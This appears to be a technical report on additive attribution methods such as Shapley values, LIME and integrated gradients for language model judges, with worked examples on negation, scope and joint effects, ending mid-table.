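# Additive Attribution and Compositional Meaning in Language Model Judgments

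## Judgments, parts and credit

Attribution divides a model's output among the parts of its input. When the output is a score for a piece of text, an attribution method gives each word, phrase or sentence a share of that score. People use the shares to check why a filter blocked a post, or which part of an answer earned a high grade. Most common methods are additive, meaning that each part gets one number and the numbers add up to the score. This format suits some language poorly, because words such as "not", "although" and "if" change what other words contribute.

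*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the one-line film review "Her acting never fails to impress" as its running example for a sentiment classifier, a model that scores how favourable a text is. The classifier gives the review a positive score. "Impress" is the most obvious reason for that score, while "fails" sounds like a complaint. "Never" has no obvious sentiment of its own, yet blanking it out turns the score negative. According to the paper, additive methods give positive credit to both "never" and "fails". Someone who sees only those credits could conclude that the classifier treats "fails" as praise.

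### Three kinds of judge

The judge is the model that gives a score or verdict, and that output is its judgment. Three types of judge are widely used, and their scores mean different things.

A classifier sorts texts into fixed classes, such as positive or negative for sentiment, or allowed or prohibited for content moderation. Its raw output for a class is a logit, an unbounded number that a fixed formula converts into a probability. For the film review, Kang and colleagues explain the logit of the positive class. With two classes and a single logit, two phrases that each add 2 to a logit of 0 raise the probability from 50% to about 88% and then to about 98%, so effects that are equal and additive in logits are neither equal nor additive in probabilities.

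A reward model also yields one number per text, on a scale without a fixed zero. Developers usually train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person has marked the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the standard rule that response 1 beats response 2 with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores and σ turns a logit into a probability. Scores of 3 and 1 therefore predict the same preference as scores of 103 and 101, and a score of 3 means little without another score to compare it with.

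The third type is an LLM judge, a general-purpose language model instructed to grade a text, often against a list of criteria called a rubric. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt and scored responses in two ways. In the first, the judge answers yes or no to each criterion, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. If a rubric has one criterion of each kind, a response that misses only the important one scores 1.3 / 2.0 = 0.65. In the second, the judge sees the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescale to between 0 and 1. The single rating gave the best results overall in their medical and scientific training runs, while the fixed weights were easier to interpret but brittle.

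Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) note in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that summing the points for satisfied criteria remains common, and propose a statistical model instead. Such a sum is additive over criteria, but it is not an additive attribution to the response's words, because whether a response meets any one criterion can depend on all its words at once.

Some LLM judges return only a verdict, such as which of two answers is better. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) treats the judge as a function from a string of words to one of K discrete outcomes. To divide a verdict among words, a method must first represent it as a number, such as the probability the model assigned to that verdict.

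### Masking and the value function

To measure what a part contributes, most of the methods discussed here take it out and run the judge again. The procedure starts by cutting the text into n parts, which may be words, clauses or sentences. The analyst then picks a set S of parts to keep, replaces every other part with some filler, and records the judge's score for the result. That score is v(S), and v is the value function. For the film review, v of all six words is the ordinary score, v of the empty set is the score of a text made only of filler, and v of every word except "never" is the score of "Her acting ___ fails to impress". Six words make 64 possible sets; twenty words make more than a million. (In Kang and colleagues' own notation S stands for the masked words, the reverse of the convention used here.)

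Papers use different fillers. Kang and colleagues use the mask token that appears in some language models' training. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) uses padding, and *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) uses an empty string for the text with nothing in it. All of these can produce strings that no one would write, which causes further problems.

The filler also sets the reference point against which credit is measured. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show how much this can matter with a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. If the reference is 0 for both inputs, each gets half the credit. If the reference is 1 for the first input and 0 for the second, the second gets all of it. Both answers are correct for the reference used, so a report of credits is incomplete unless it states the reference.

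### The Shapley value

Given v, scoring a part alone can give it too little credit. Chen and colleagues consider a negative review: "It is not heartwarming or entertaining. It just sucks." The word "not" matters a good deal to the verdict, but it has no sentiment by itself, so its solo score should be close to zero. Another method removes a part from the full text and credits it with the drop in score, but these credits can add up to more than the full score. Naudot and colleagues give the case of two parts that score 1 together and 0 in any other combination. Removing either part lowers the score by 1, so the two credits add up to 2 for a score of 1.

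The Shapley value avoids both extremes by averaging over contexts. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 in cooperative game theory, as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. For a text, imagine starting from pure filler and restoring the parts one at a time in random order. Each part changes the score when it arrives, and that change is its marginal contribution. The Shapley value of a part is its average marginal contribution over all possible orders:

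$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here N is the set of all n parts, and |S| is the number of parts in S. The term in brackets is the change from adding part i to S. The fraction in front is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the parts in S come before i.

A text with two independent remarks makes the calculation short. Let A be "The acting is superb" and B "The script is clever", and suppose a classifier gives these logits:

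| Parts kept | v(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 0.2 |
| A only | 1.7 |
| B only | 1.0 |
| A and B | 2.5 |

Two parts can be added in two orders, each with weight ½. If A comes first, it raises the score from 0.2 to 1.7; if it comes second, it raises the score from 1.0 to 2.5. The gain is 1.5 in both orders, so A's Shapley value is 1.5. B adds 0.8 in either position, so its value is 0.8. Each remark adds the same amount whether or not the other is present, so the effects are purely additive and one number per part describes them completely.

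Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions, or axioms, for every possible v. *Efficiency* requires the credits to add up to the total, which for texts is v(N) − v(∅) because the judge gives even an empty text some score. In the example, the credits add up to 1.5 + 0.8 = 2.3, which is 2.5 minus the 0.2 for pure filler. This subtraction is convenient with reward models because it cancels any constant in their scores. *Symmetry* gives equal credit to two parts that make the same difference to every combination of the other parts. The *null-player* axiom gives zero credit to a part that never changes the score.

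The last axiom is *linearity*: if one score is a weighted sum of others, its credits are the same weighted sum of their credits. For a rubric with fixed weights, an analyst can therefore compute the credits for each criterion separately and then combine them using the rubric's weights.

Efficiency can fail when the judge is an LLM, because LLM judges usually sample their output and can give the same masked text different scores on two runs. Naudot and colleagues prove that the credits then need not add up to the total, because terms that should cancel no longer do. They fix this by storing the first score of each masked version and reusing it. This restores efficiency for the stored scores, but a new set of runs could produce different credits.

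The axioms are rules for dividing up a score, regardless of what produced it. They don't require the score to be a sum of separate effects, and they don't refer to meaning.

### Compositional meaning

Linguists and philosophers have their own account of how parts make up a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) states the traditional principle that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents determine what the expression means. Defenders of the principle point out that people understand sentences they have never encountered, and that someone who understands one sentence can usually understand others that recombine its parts.

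The meaning of a phrase depends on its structure as well as its words. "Big dogs and cats" can mean big dogs and big cats, or big dogs and cats of any size. Both readings have the same words in the same order and differ only in how the words are grouped.

The principle also leaves open how the parts combine, and addition is rarely a good model of it. In the logician Gottlob Frege's treatment, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses as an example, "conquered" stands for a function that takes two objects and returns true or false. "Caesar conquered Gaul" is true because that function returns "true" for Caesar and Gaul. We can't sensibly assign a percentage of that truth to "conquered". "Never" similarly takes "fails to impress" and yields something close to its opposite.

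Philosophers dispute how far the principle of compositionality reaches. Opponents cite expressions whose meaning seems to depend on the speaker's intentions or the setting, even though no single part shows that dependence. Philosophers generally agree that the principle doesn't cover some kinds of meaning, such as conversational implicature, which is what a speaker conveys without saying it. For example, a reviewer who writes only that an actor "knew all her lines" implies that there was little else to praise. The dispute changes little for attribution, because a fixed value for each word is even harder to defend if context outside the sentence also shapes the sentence's meaning.

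None of this proves that a given judge combines words as an English speaker does. A crude classifier could assign every word a fixed number and add up the numbers. An additive attribution of its scores would be exactly right, but the classifier would wrongly score "never fails to impress" as negative if its numbers for "never" and "fails" were negative enough.

### Judge error and attribution error

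That crude classifier is an example of judge error, where the judgment does not fit the text. Attribution error is a fault in the explanation, where the credits misrepresent how the score came about, though the score itself may be sensible. The two errors are independent, and an accurate attribution of a bad judgment is useful.

Errors by LLM judges are common, and a body of research studies them. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes "vacuous credit", in which LLM judges give high marks on a criterion although the response lacks the information or action it asks for. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model against five different judges and found that the choice of judge alone produced a substantial spread in scores. At best, a faithful attribution would identify the spans that led to such marks, without correcting them.

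Attribution error is harder to see, because there is no independent record of how a judge arrived at its score. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. An explanation can have one without the other, and the paper suggests that a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case when a court relies on it. Disagreement between methods is a warning sign. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of that disagreement is harmless, since methods with different reference points measure different things. But a user who sees one set of credits without being told what it measures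 can easily draw a false conclusion.

If "fails" gets positive credit, the classifier may have learned that "fails" is a good sign, which would be judge error. Or it may handle "never fails" correctly, and the method has assigned part of the phrase's credit to "fails". The credits alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. But if "Her acting fails to impress" gets a low score, the classifier does not treat "fails" as praise in that setting. The reversal when "never" is blanked out also suggests this, although a sentence with a missing word is weaker evidence than a natural one.

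Such checks are not always conclusive. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers assess faithfulness through indirect tests with different assumptions, and that the conclusions can vary with the task and the model. From here on, this report deals mainly with attribution error, and discusses judge error wherever the two cannot be distinguished from the evidence.

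### From score to reward

The distinction matters in practice because developers train models on judges' scores. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes responses to prompts, the judge scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. The process then repeats with new responses. Gunjal and colleagues had the open model Qwen2.5-7B write 16 responses to each prompt, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In policy gradients, the usual family of algorithms, the update for each token (a word or piece of a word) is the direction that makes the token more likely, multiplied by a number for how good the outcome was. As Lambert explains, a positive number makes the token more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. That number normally comes from one score for the whole response, often after subtracting the average score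 of other responses to the same prompt, so the updates treat strong and weak passages much the same. To distinguish between passages, several methods now give each span its own credit and turn it into rewards for the tokens in that span. The optimiser acts on these credits even when they are misplaced, as when "fails" receives a positive credit that belongs to the whole phrase "never fails".

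## How additive scores divide a joint effect

The word "fails" can receive positive credit because of how the Shapley value is defined, even without a bug or a crude approximation. To see why, we can break the judge's score into pieces, one for each set of parts, and track which parts get credit from each piece.

### Separate and joint effects

The separate effect of a part A is the change it makes when added to pure filler, v({A}) − v(∅). The joint effect of two parts is whatever their separate effects leave unexplained when both are present:

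$$m(\{A,B\})=v(\{A,B\})-v(\{A\})-v(\{B\})+v(\varnothing)$$

The same subtraction works for larger sets. The joint effect of three parts is what remains of the score change after subtracting the three separate effects and the three pairwise ones. In general, the Möbius coefficient of a set S is

$$m(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T)$$

with m(∅) = v(∅). Game theorists call it the Harsanyi dividend. Each coefficient is a remainder, so adding the coefficients back up restores the score:

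$$v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}m(T)$$

This rewriting loses nothing. A text with n parts has 2ⁿ values of v and 2ⁿ coefficients, and either list determines the other.

Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, give a small example with all the numbers. They used BART-Large-MNLI, a language model from Meta, to sort one-sentence company descriptions into industry sectors. For a description of the lending company Upstart, they recorded the probability of "finance" with and without two words:

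| Text | Probability of finance |
|---|---|
| The company is a leading marketplace. | 0.16 |
| The company is a leading AI marketplace. | 0.03 |
| The company is a leading lending marketplace. | 0.82 |
| The company is a leading AI lending marketplace. | 0.33 |

On its own, "AI" lowers the probability by 0.13 and "lending" raises it by 0.66. If the effects were additive, the full sentence would score 0.69. It scores 0.33, so the joint effect is −0.36.

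The size of a joint effect depends on the scale of the score. In log-odds (the logit of "finance" against all other sectors), the same four results give separate effects of about −1.8 and +3.2, and a joint effect of about −0.4. The joint effect is therefore about an eighth the size of the effect of "lending" in log-odds, compared with over half in probabilities. Much of the apparent interaction between the two words comes from the curve that turns logits into probabilities.

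### The equal split

Now restore the parts one at a time in random order, as in the definition of the Shapley value. The coefficient m(T) enters the score when the last member of T arrives, and that last part collects all of it. Each of the |T| members is equally likely to be last, so each collects m(T)/|T| on average. Adding up over every set that contains part i gives

$$\phi_i=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{m(T)}{|T|}$$

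The Shapley value gives each part all of its separate effect, half of each pairwise effect it is involved in, a third of each three-way effect, and so on. "Lending" gets 0.66 − 0.18 = 0.48 and "AI" gets −0.13 − 0.18 = −0.31, the values Chen and Guo report.

Shapley's axioms also require a joint effect to be divided equally. Sarpong and Commey show this with a game that is worth 1 if every member of the set T is present and 0 otherwise. Parts outside T get no credit, by the null-player axiom. The members of T are interchangeable, so they get equal credit by symmetry. Their credits add up to 1 by efficiency, so each member gets 1/|T|. All value functions that are zero when no parts are present are weighted sums of such games, so linearity determines their credits too.

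The symmetry step ignores the roles of words. A joint effect needs all of its words, so masking any one of them removes it, whichever word modifies which. An unequal split would need other information, such as a grammatical analysis. Splitting the effect equally is therefore well justified when only v is available, but the resulting credits for "never" and "fails" cannot show that "never" reverses "fails".

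### Different value functions with the same credits

Going from coefficients to credits does lose information. Here are three games with two parts, all with v(∅) = 0:

| | Independent | Both needed | Clashing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of A alone | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Score of B alone | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Score of A and B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Joint effect m({A,B}) | 0 | 2 | −4 |
| Shapley value of each part | 1 | 1 | 1 |
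| Change when A is deleted from the full text | −1 | −2 | +1 |

Someone who sees only the credits cannot tell the three games apart, even though deleting A lowers the score by one point in the independent game, lowers it by two when both parts are needed, and raises it in the clashing game. Adding any amount t to the joint effect and subtracting t/2 from each separate effect produces another game with the same credits. So in a text of two or more parts, any credit for a part is compatible with any effect of deleting it.

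A text with n parts has 2ⁿ − 1 coefficients, not counting m(∅), but only n credits, so the gap grows quickly with length. The six-word film review has 63 coefficients and 6 credits, which leaves 57 independent ways to change the value function without changing any credit.

Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues use formulas to show the same problem in *Shapley Residuals* (2021). The models x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + 2x₂x₃ both output 3 when all inputs are 1. If the inputs are independent and average zero, each input gets a Shapley value of 1 in both models. But in the second model, raising x₂ from 1 increases the output twice as fast as raising x₁ from 1.

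An input's share of a joint effect can also cancel its separate effect. Kumar and colleagues imagine an admissions model, g + d − 2dg, where g codes the applicant's gender and d the department, each as 1 or −1, and a positive output means admission. An applicant with g = d = 1 gets an output of 0 and is rejected. If the inputs are independent and average zero, gender's credit is zero (+1 from its separate effect and −1 from half the joint effect of −2), even though the same applicant with the other gender would be admitted.

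A similar cancellation occurred in a small decision tree that Kumar and colleagues trained to predict office occupancy from the light level and the hour. One light reading raised the predicted probability of occupancy by 0.16 when the hour was unknown and lowered it by 0.24 when the hour was known to be 10. These effects average −0.04, which makes the reading look irrelevant.

The Shapley residual measures how much a part's Shapley value leaves out. The method treats the sets of parts as corners of a cube, with an edge between any two sets that differ by one part, and records the score change along each edge. For part i, it keeps the changes from adding i, sets the others to zero, and uses least squares to find the game whose changes come closest to that pattern. The value of the full set in the fitted game is the Shapley value of i. The Shapley residual is the remaining difference between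 the pattern and the fitted game's changes.

A part's residual is zero exactly when the part adds the same amount in every context. A group also has a residual, which is zero exactly when the group does not interact with anything outside it. In x₁ + 2x₂x₃, the residuals of x₂ and x₃ are non-zero, but the residual of the pair is zero, so the two interact only with each other. When a game has two parts, the length of each residual is half the absolute joint effect, which gives 0, 1 and 2 in the three games above.

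Residuals take a lot of computation because the exact calculation needs all 2ⁿ scores. Kumar and colleagues put the practical limit at 20 to 30 features. They also say nobody has yet tested whether residuals help people make better decisions.

### What other methods do with a product

The simplest pure interaction is the product of two inputs, which is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. Additive methods divide even this score differently from one another, and their results differ more with three factors.

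| Method | Credit to each of two factors | Credit to each of three factors |
|---|---|---|
| Each part alone, against filler | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Linear surrogate, all masks weighted equally | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| LASSO surrogate, same masks | below 1/2 | below 1/4 |
| Gradient × input, gradient at the text | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient × input, gradient at the filler | 0 | 0 |
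| Integrated gradients | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Leave-one-out credits a part with the drop in the model's output when that part is deleted, so every member of a set gets the whole joint effect. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an image model that recognises a study room. A book contributes 3 by itself, and a desk, a lamp and the book together contribute another 2. The book's Shapley value is 3⅔, while its leave-one-out score is 5. The leave-one-out score is the right one for someone who wants to know the effect of deleting the book.

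LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) approximates the judge near one text with a simple model, called a surrogate. It deletes words at random, runs the judge on the resulting versions, and fits a weighted sum of word indicators to the outputs, counting versions closer to the original more heavily. For a linear function, *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) proves that LIME's coefficients are proportional to the function's gradient, but that poor parameter choices can make LIME miss important features. For a product of word indicators, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derives the exact coefficients, which are large and positive for words in the product and small for all other words. LIME therefore identifies the right words, but its output looks the same as it would if each of them had a separate effect.

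If all four masked versions count equally, the best linear fit to the two-factor product is −1/4 plus 1/2 for each word present. It predicts 0.75 for the full text instead of 1, and −0.25 for pure filler instead of 0. All four predictions are off by 0.25.

A different choice of weights turns this regression into the Shapley value. Sarpong and Commey describe KernelSHAP, which weights a masked version with k of n parts kept by

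$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n-k)}$$

The Shapley kernel gives infinite weight to the empty text and the full text, so the fit has to match the model's output on both exactly. LIME and Shapley values therefore differ mainly in which masked texts they weight most.

LASSO is linear regression with a penalty on the total absolute size of the coefficients. The penalty sets weak coefficients to zero, which shortens the explanation. In the two-factor product, it shrinks both coefficients at the same rate, and a large enough penalty removes both. It removes larger groups more easily because, with equal weights, each member of a k-part joint effect starts with only 1/2ᵏ⁻¹ of the effect. A five-part effect of size 1 therefore appears as five coefficients of about 0.06, and a penalty that keeps a lone word with an effect of 0.1 can remove all five.

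Gradient methods need inputs that can vary continuously, so for text they use embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside a model. Multiplying an embedding by the gradient of the score gives a first-order Taylor estimate of the change in score from shrinking that embedding to zero. For a product x₁x₂ at (1, 1), the slope with respect to x₁ is x₂, so each factor gets credit for the whole product. At the reference point (0, 0), both slopes are zero, so the explanation omits the product. Deng and colleagues list gradient × input among the methods that keep only separate effects, which is true for this product when the gradient is taken at the reference point. Sarpong and Commey add that an important input can get almost no credit where the score is locally flat.

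Integrated gradients averages the slope along a straight line from the reference point to the text and multiplies the result by the change in the input. For x₁x₂ the average slope is 1/2, so the split is equal. But for x₁²x₂ the method gives two thirds to x₁ and one third to x₂. The Shapley value still gives half to each, because it only compares "present" with "absent".

Deng and colleagues propose three tests of a faithful attribution. A separate effect should go entirely to its own part, a joint effect should go only to its members, and the members' shares should add up to the whole effect. Shapley values and integrated gradients both pass, even though they can divide the same product differently, because the tests allow any division among the members that adds up to the whole effect.

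### Formal limits

Some researchers have tried to prove how bad the best additive explanation must be. You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, study self-attributing networks, whose output is by construction a sum of contributions. In the per-feature version, each contribution belongs to one feature. If αᵢ is the credit of part i, the insertion error for a set S is

$$\Bigl|\,v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\alpha_i\,\Bigr|$$

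and the total insertion error adds this up over all 2ⁿ sets. Their theorem concerns one specific function. The features are binary and fall into three blocks of equal size, and the target is the product of all features in blocks one and two plus the product of all features in blocks two and three. You and colleagues prove that a linear program gives a lower bound on the total error of any per-feature explanation. The proof allows the credits to be any numbers at all, so it covers additive attributions in general.

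With one feature per block, the function is x₁x₂ + x₂x₃, and the minimum total error can be found by hand. It is 2, reached by giving x₂ a credit of 1 and the other features 0. The Shapley values are ½, 1 and ½, and their total error is 4. An explanation can therefore satisfy all of Shapley's axioms and still have twice the minimum total error.

You et al. solved the program for up to 20 features and fitted an exponential curve to the results. Exponential growth beyond that is a conjecture, and it is less serious than it sounds because the number of masked versions doubles with every added feature. With 18 features, an explanation that gives every feature zero credit has a total error of 128 over 262,144 masked versions, or about 0.0005 per version. The average is this small because nearly all those versions score zero. The errors occur in the few versions where at least one product is intact,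 including the full text, and those are the ones a user cares about.

For a single product, how well additive credits can do depends on whether the test inserts or deletes features. The total insertion error can be kept to at most 1 for a product of any length, because credits of zero are wrong only for the complete set. Deletion is harder because removing any one factor makes the product zero, and so does removing any two. Every factor would therefore need a credit of 1, while every pair of credits would also have to add up to 1. You et al. prove a lower bound on the deletion error too, and again conjecture that it grows exponentially.

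Assigning credit to groups of features removes the error entirely. You et al. prove that m groups are enough for zero insertion and deletion error on any polynomial with m terms, where each term depends on its own group of features. For keep-or-mask inputs, this follows from the Möbius decomposition, with one group for each non-zero coefficient. But someone has to find the right groups, and a real judge may have a great many.

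Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask what a user can infer from a credit. Suppose the user wants to know how the output responds when one feature moves within a small range around its current value, and must decide between two answers, such as "it rises" and "it falls". Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including Shapley methods and integrated gradients. Complete means efficient, with the average output over the reference inputs as the starting point. Linear means that, if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the credit that its own function would earn alone. Whatever rule the user applies to the credits, the worst-case rate of true negatives is at most one minus the worst-case rate of true positives, which is no better than a coin toss can achieve.

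The proof needs two assumptions. First, the feature must vary continuously around its current value, and some reference inputs must lie outside the range of interest. Second, the set of possible models must be rich enough to contain any model that behaves as specified inside the range and is piecewise linear outside it. One can then hold the model's behaviour fixed near the input and change it elsewhere to give the feature any desired credit. You et al. contrast their own simple products with the complex functions in this theorem, but the contrast is weaker than it sounds, because the theorem needs a rich set of models, not complex individual counterexamples.

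Bilodeau and colleagues say that the result extends to discrete features with more than a few values. A word that is either kept or masked has only two values, so the theorem does not apply directly to most of the text methods here. The three two-part games show the corresponding problem for masks without the theorem, since deletion has opposite effects in them even when the credits are equal.

Worst cases can be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For a simple family of one-input models, axⁿ − x with a drawn from a normal distribution, they prove that under mild conditions the credit and the local slope have different signs between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP, a widely used family of Shapley methods, and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all tests. Plain gradients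 and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. None of the tests used text.

They suggest deciding on the question first and then querying the model repeatedly. In one worked example, this took roughly 20,000 runs for ten continuous features. A text can require far fewer runs, because one additional run shows how deleting a phrase changes the score.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a separate limit, which concerns rankings of features that carry overlapping information and holds even without interactions.

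### The case for additive scores

A complete list of joint effects is too long for most readers to use, and any summary leaves something out. The Shapley value gives each part's average effect across contexts, without showing how that effect varies. It is also the sum that best fits the model's outputs on masked texts under the weighting used in KernelSHAP.

Chen and Guo add an argument specific to language. They use baseline Shapley values, which replace a removed phrase with neutral wording instead of a mask, so "earnings" might become "financial statement". They prove that these credits follow several rules that a financial analyst would expect:

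- If a word raises the score in every context, compared with its neutral replacement, its credit is not negative.
- If one word scores at least as high as another in every context, swapping it in never lowers the credit.
- If the same word has at least as large an effect in one model as in another in every context, its credit is at least as large there.

Chen and Guo illustrate the rules with FinBERT, a sentiment model for financial text that scores from −1 to 1. In a sentence about a company reporting strong earnings, "strong" gets 0.95 and "earnings" gets 0.05. When "stable" replaces "strong", the adjective gets 0.57 and "earnings" gets 0.34, so the credit for "earnings" depends heavily on the word beside it. They explain that "stable" is vague until the reader knows what is stable, and describe the result as a complex interaction. They also show that Shapley values cannot in general be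 used to compare one word's importance in one model with a different word's importance in another.

These guarantees depend on their conditions holding in every context, so they cover a word like "strong" only as long as nothing in the sentence reverses its effect, as negation does. They also support inferences only from the model's behaviour to the credits. In a sentence about Tesla, "gross margin" gets a credit of 0.12 and "earnings" 0.04, and Chen and Guo cite one of their axioms in concluding that gross margin matters more. That axiom guarantees that a consistently stronger phrase gets at least as much credit, but not that a phrase with more credit is consistently stronger. In the clashing game above, A has a positive credit although the text would score higher without it.

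In the Upstart sentence, "lending" raises the probability of finance whether or not "AI" is present, so its positive credit has the correct sign in both contexts. Its credit of 0.48 also correctly gives the average amount the word adds over the two orders. But the word adds 0.66 to the bare sentence, while deleting it from the full sentence removes only 0.30. The average would mislead an editor who wants to know the effect of cutting the word, and the credits don't show that the two figures differ.

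Additive scores work well as a first pass. Chen and Guo's classifier rated a description of the Voleon Group, a hedge fund, as 64% technology and 14% finance. The phrase "artificial intelligence and machine learning" received a credit of 0.50 for technology and −0.20 for finance, while "quantitative investment management" received only 0.11 for finance. Chen and Guo concluded that the model was rather insensitive to some financial terms and suggested training it further on financial text. That is a reasonable lead, but a small credit can also result from two large effects that cancel, as in the office lights example. Three phrases have eight combinations, and the Shapley calculation already requires a score for each, so printing those scores beside the credits would show which explanation is right.

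## Negation and double negation

The word "not" has little sentiment of its own but can reverse the sentiment of the words after it, so most of its influence appears in joint effects. Two games with invented scores show what happens when those effects are split equally. Positive scores mean praise, negative scores mean criticism, and pure filler scores 0.

| | "not good" | "never fails" |
|---|---|---|
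| Score of the first word alone | −0.5 | −1 |
| Score of the second word alone | 2 | −1 |
| Score of both words | −1.5 | 2 |
| Joint effect | −3 | 4 |
| Shapley value of the first word | −2 | 1 |
| Shapley value of the second word | 0.5 | 1 |

In "not good", the separate effects add up to 1.5 but the phrase scores −1.5, so the joint effect is −3. Splitting this equally between the words gives "good" a credit of 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and "not" a credit of −0.5 − 1.5 = −2. This puts all the blame on "not", even though adding "good" to "not" also lowers the score, from −0.5 to −1.5. The credit of 0.5 is the average of the effect of "good" when it is added first (+2) and when it is added second (−1). If the judge were slightly harsher and scored "not good" at −2.5, the joint effect would be −4 and "good" would get zero credit, so it would disappear from the explanation.

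In "never fails", each word alone lowers the score by 1, but the phrase scores 2. The joint effect is therefore 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. Each word's credit is its own effect plus half the joint effect, or −1 + 2 = +1. Whichever word is added first lowers the score by 1, and the other then raises it by 3, so neither word ever adds 1. Two unrelated words of mild praise would receive the same credits.

The film review from Kang and colleagues follows this pattern, with "never" and "fails" each receiving positive additive credit. Their method instead returns the two words as a pair, which they call a double negative.

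Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, argue that a sentiment model should show an interaction between a negation word and the word it modifies, and that a model without one "needs fixing". They looked for such pairs in a hundred test sentences scored by a convolutional network, an older type of classifier. In "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", the interaction that captures the negation amounted to 0.778 of the total change in score. To save computation, they searched for interactions only among words with high additive credit. This shortcut can miss negation. In the harsher version of "not good", a screen based on Shapley values would discard "good" because it has zero credit, and would therefore miss the largest effect in the phrase.

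### Scope

"Not" acts on a phrase, which linguists call its scope. In "Frenetic but not really funny", an example from *SentiBERT* (Yin, Meng and Chang, 2020), "not" changes the sentiment of "really funny" but does not affect "frenetic".

Moving "not" changes which words interact. In "The plot is not clever, and the acting is good", it interacts with "clever", while in "The plot is clever, and the acting is not good", it interacts with "good". Suppose that each adjective adds 2 by itself, "not" adds −0.5, and "not" has a joint effect of −3 with the adjective in its scope. Both reviews then score 0.5. In each, the additive credits are −2 for "not", 0.5 for the adjective in its scope, and 2 for the other adjective. The credits for the adjectives therefore change when "not" moves, but the credit of 0.5 for "clever" in the first review makes it look like faint praise for the plot, which the review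 criticises.

A smaller move can leave every pairwise effect unchanged. Take "not really funny" and "really not funny", with these illustrative scores:

| Words kept | "not really funny" | "really not funny" |
|---|---|---|
| "funny" | 2 | 2 |
| "really" | 0 | 0 |
| "not" | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| "really" and "funny" | 3 | 3 |
| "not" and "funny" | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| "not" and "really" | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| all three | −1 | −2.5 |

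"Not really funny" and "really not funny" score the same once any word is missing, so the whole difference in meaning is in the three-way Möbius coefficient, which is −0.5 for the first phrase and −2 for the second. The Shapley value splits the extra −1.5 evenly among the three words, lowering each word's credit by 0.5. The credit for "really" falls from about 0.33 to −0.17, but the credits don't show that the word has gone from being negated to strengthening the negation.

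SentiBERT builds scope into the classifier by combining word vectors along the sentence's parse tree, and it learns from sentiment labels for phrases as well as whole sentences. On five-class phrase labels it reached 68.3% accuracy, against 64.5% for a version of the language model BERT that averages the word vectors in each phrase. The gap grew to about 15 percentage points for phrases whose sentiment differed from that of both their parts, and it also widened with the number of negation words in a sentence. The comparison probably understates how much accuracy is lost by ignoring structure, because BERT's word vectors already carry information about neighbouring words.

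How an analyst splits the text also matters. If it is split into words, "not happy" has two parts that can interact, but "unhappy" is a single part with one credit, so its negation cannot appear as an interaction. Models may also treat the two forms differently. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports very different accuracy on the same content depending on whether a prefix or the word "not" expresses the negation.

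### Adding judges and composing judges

Some classifiers handle negation by adding token scores. Sun, Li and Lu (2023) studied several small networks in *Unraveling Feature Extraction Mechanisms in Neural Networks*, first mathematically and then by training them on film reviews. In their basic self-attention model, a text's score is a weighted sum of its tokens' scores. "Not" occurred 2,086 times in negative training examples and 813 times in positive ones, so it acquired a negative score.

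The negative score of "not" imitated negation in front of a positive adjective by lowering the total. In front of a negative adjective, it lowered the total further, so the model scored phrases like "not bad" as worse than "bad". Sun and colleagues saw similar patterns in a convolutional network and even in a Transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A model that multiplies the vectors of neighbouring words captured the way "not" reverses an adjective's sentiment. These networks were tiny and learned from scratch on one task, so they are weak evidence about today's judges, but they show how a judge that adds word scores gets double negation wrong.

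An attribution may not reveal which kind of judge produced a score. The composing judge in the next table uses the scores from the two games, and the adding judge gives each word a fixed number:

| Text scored | Composing judge | Adding judge |
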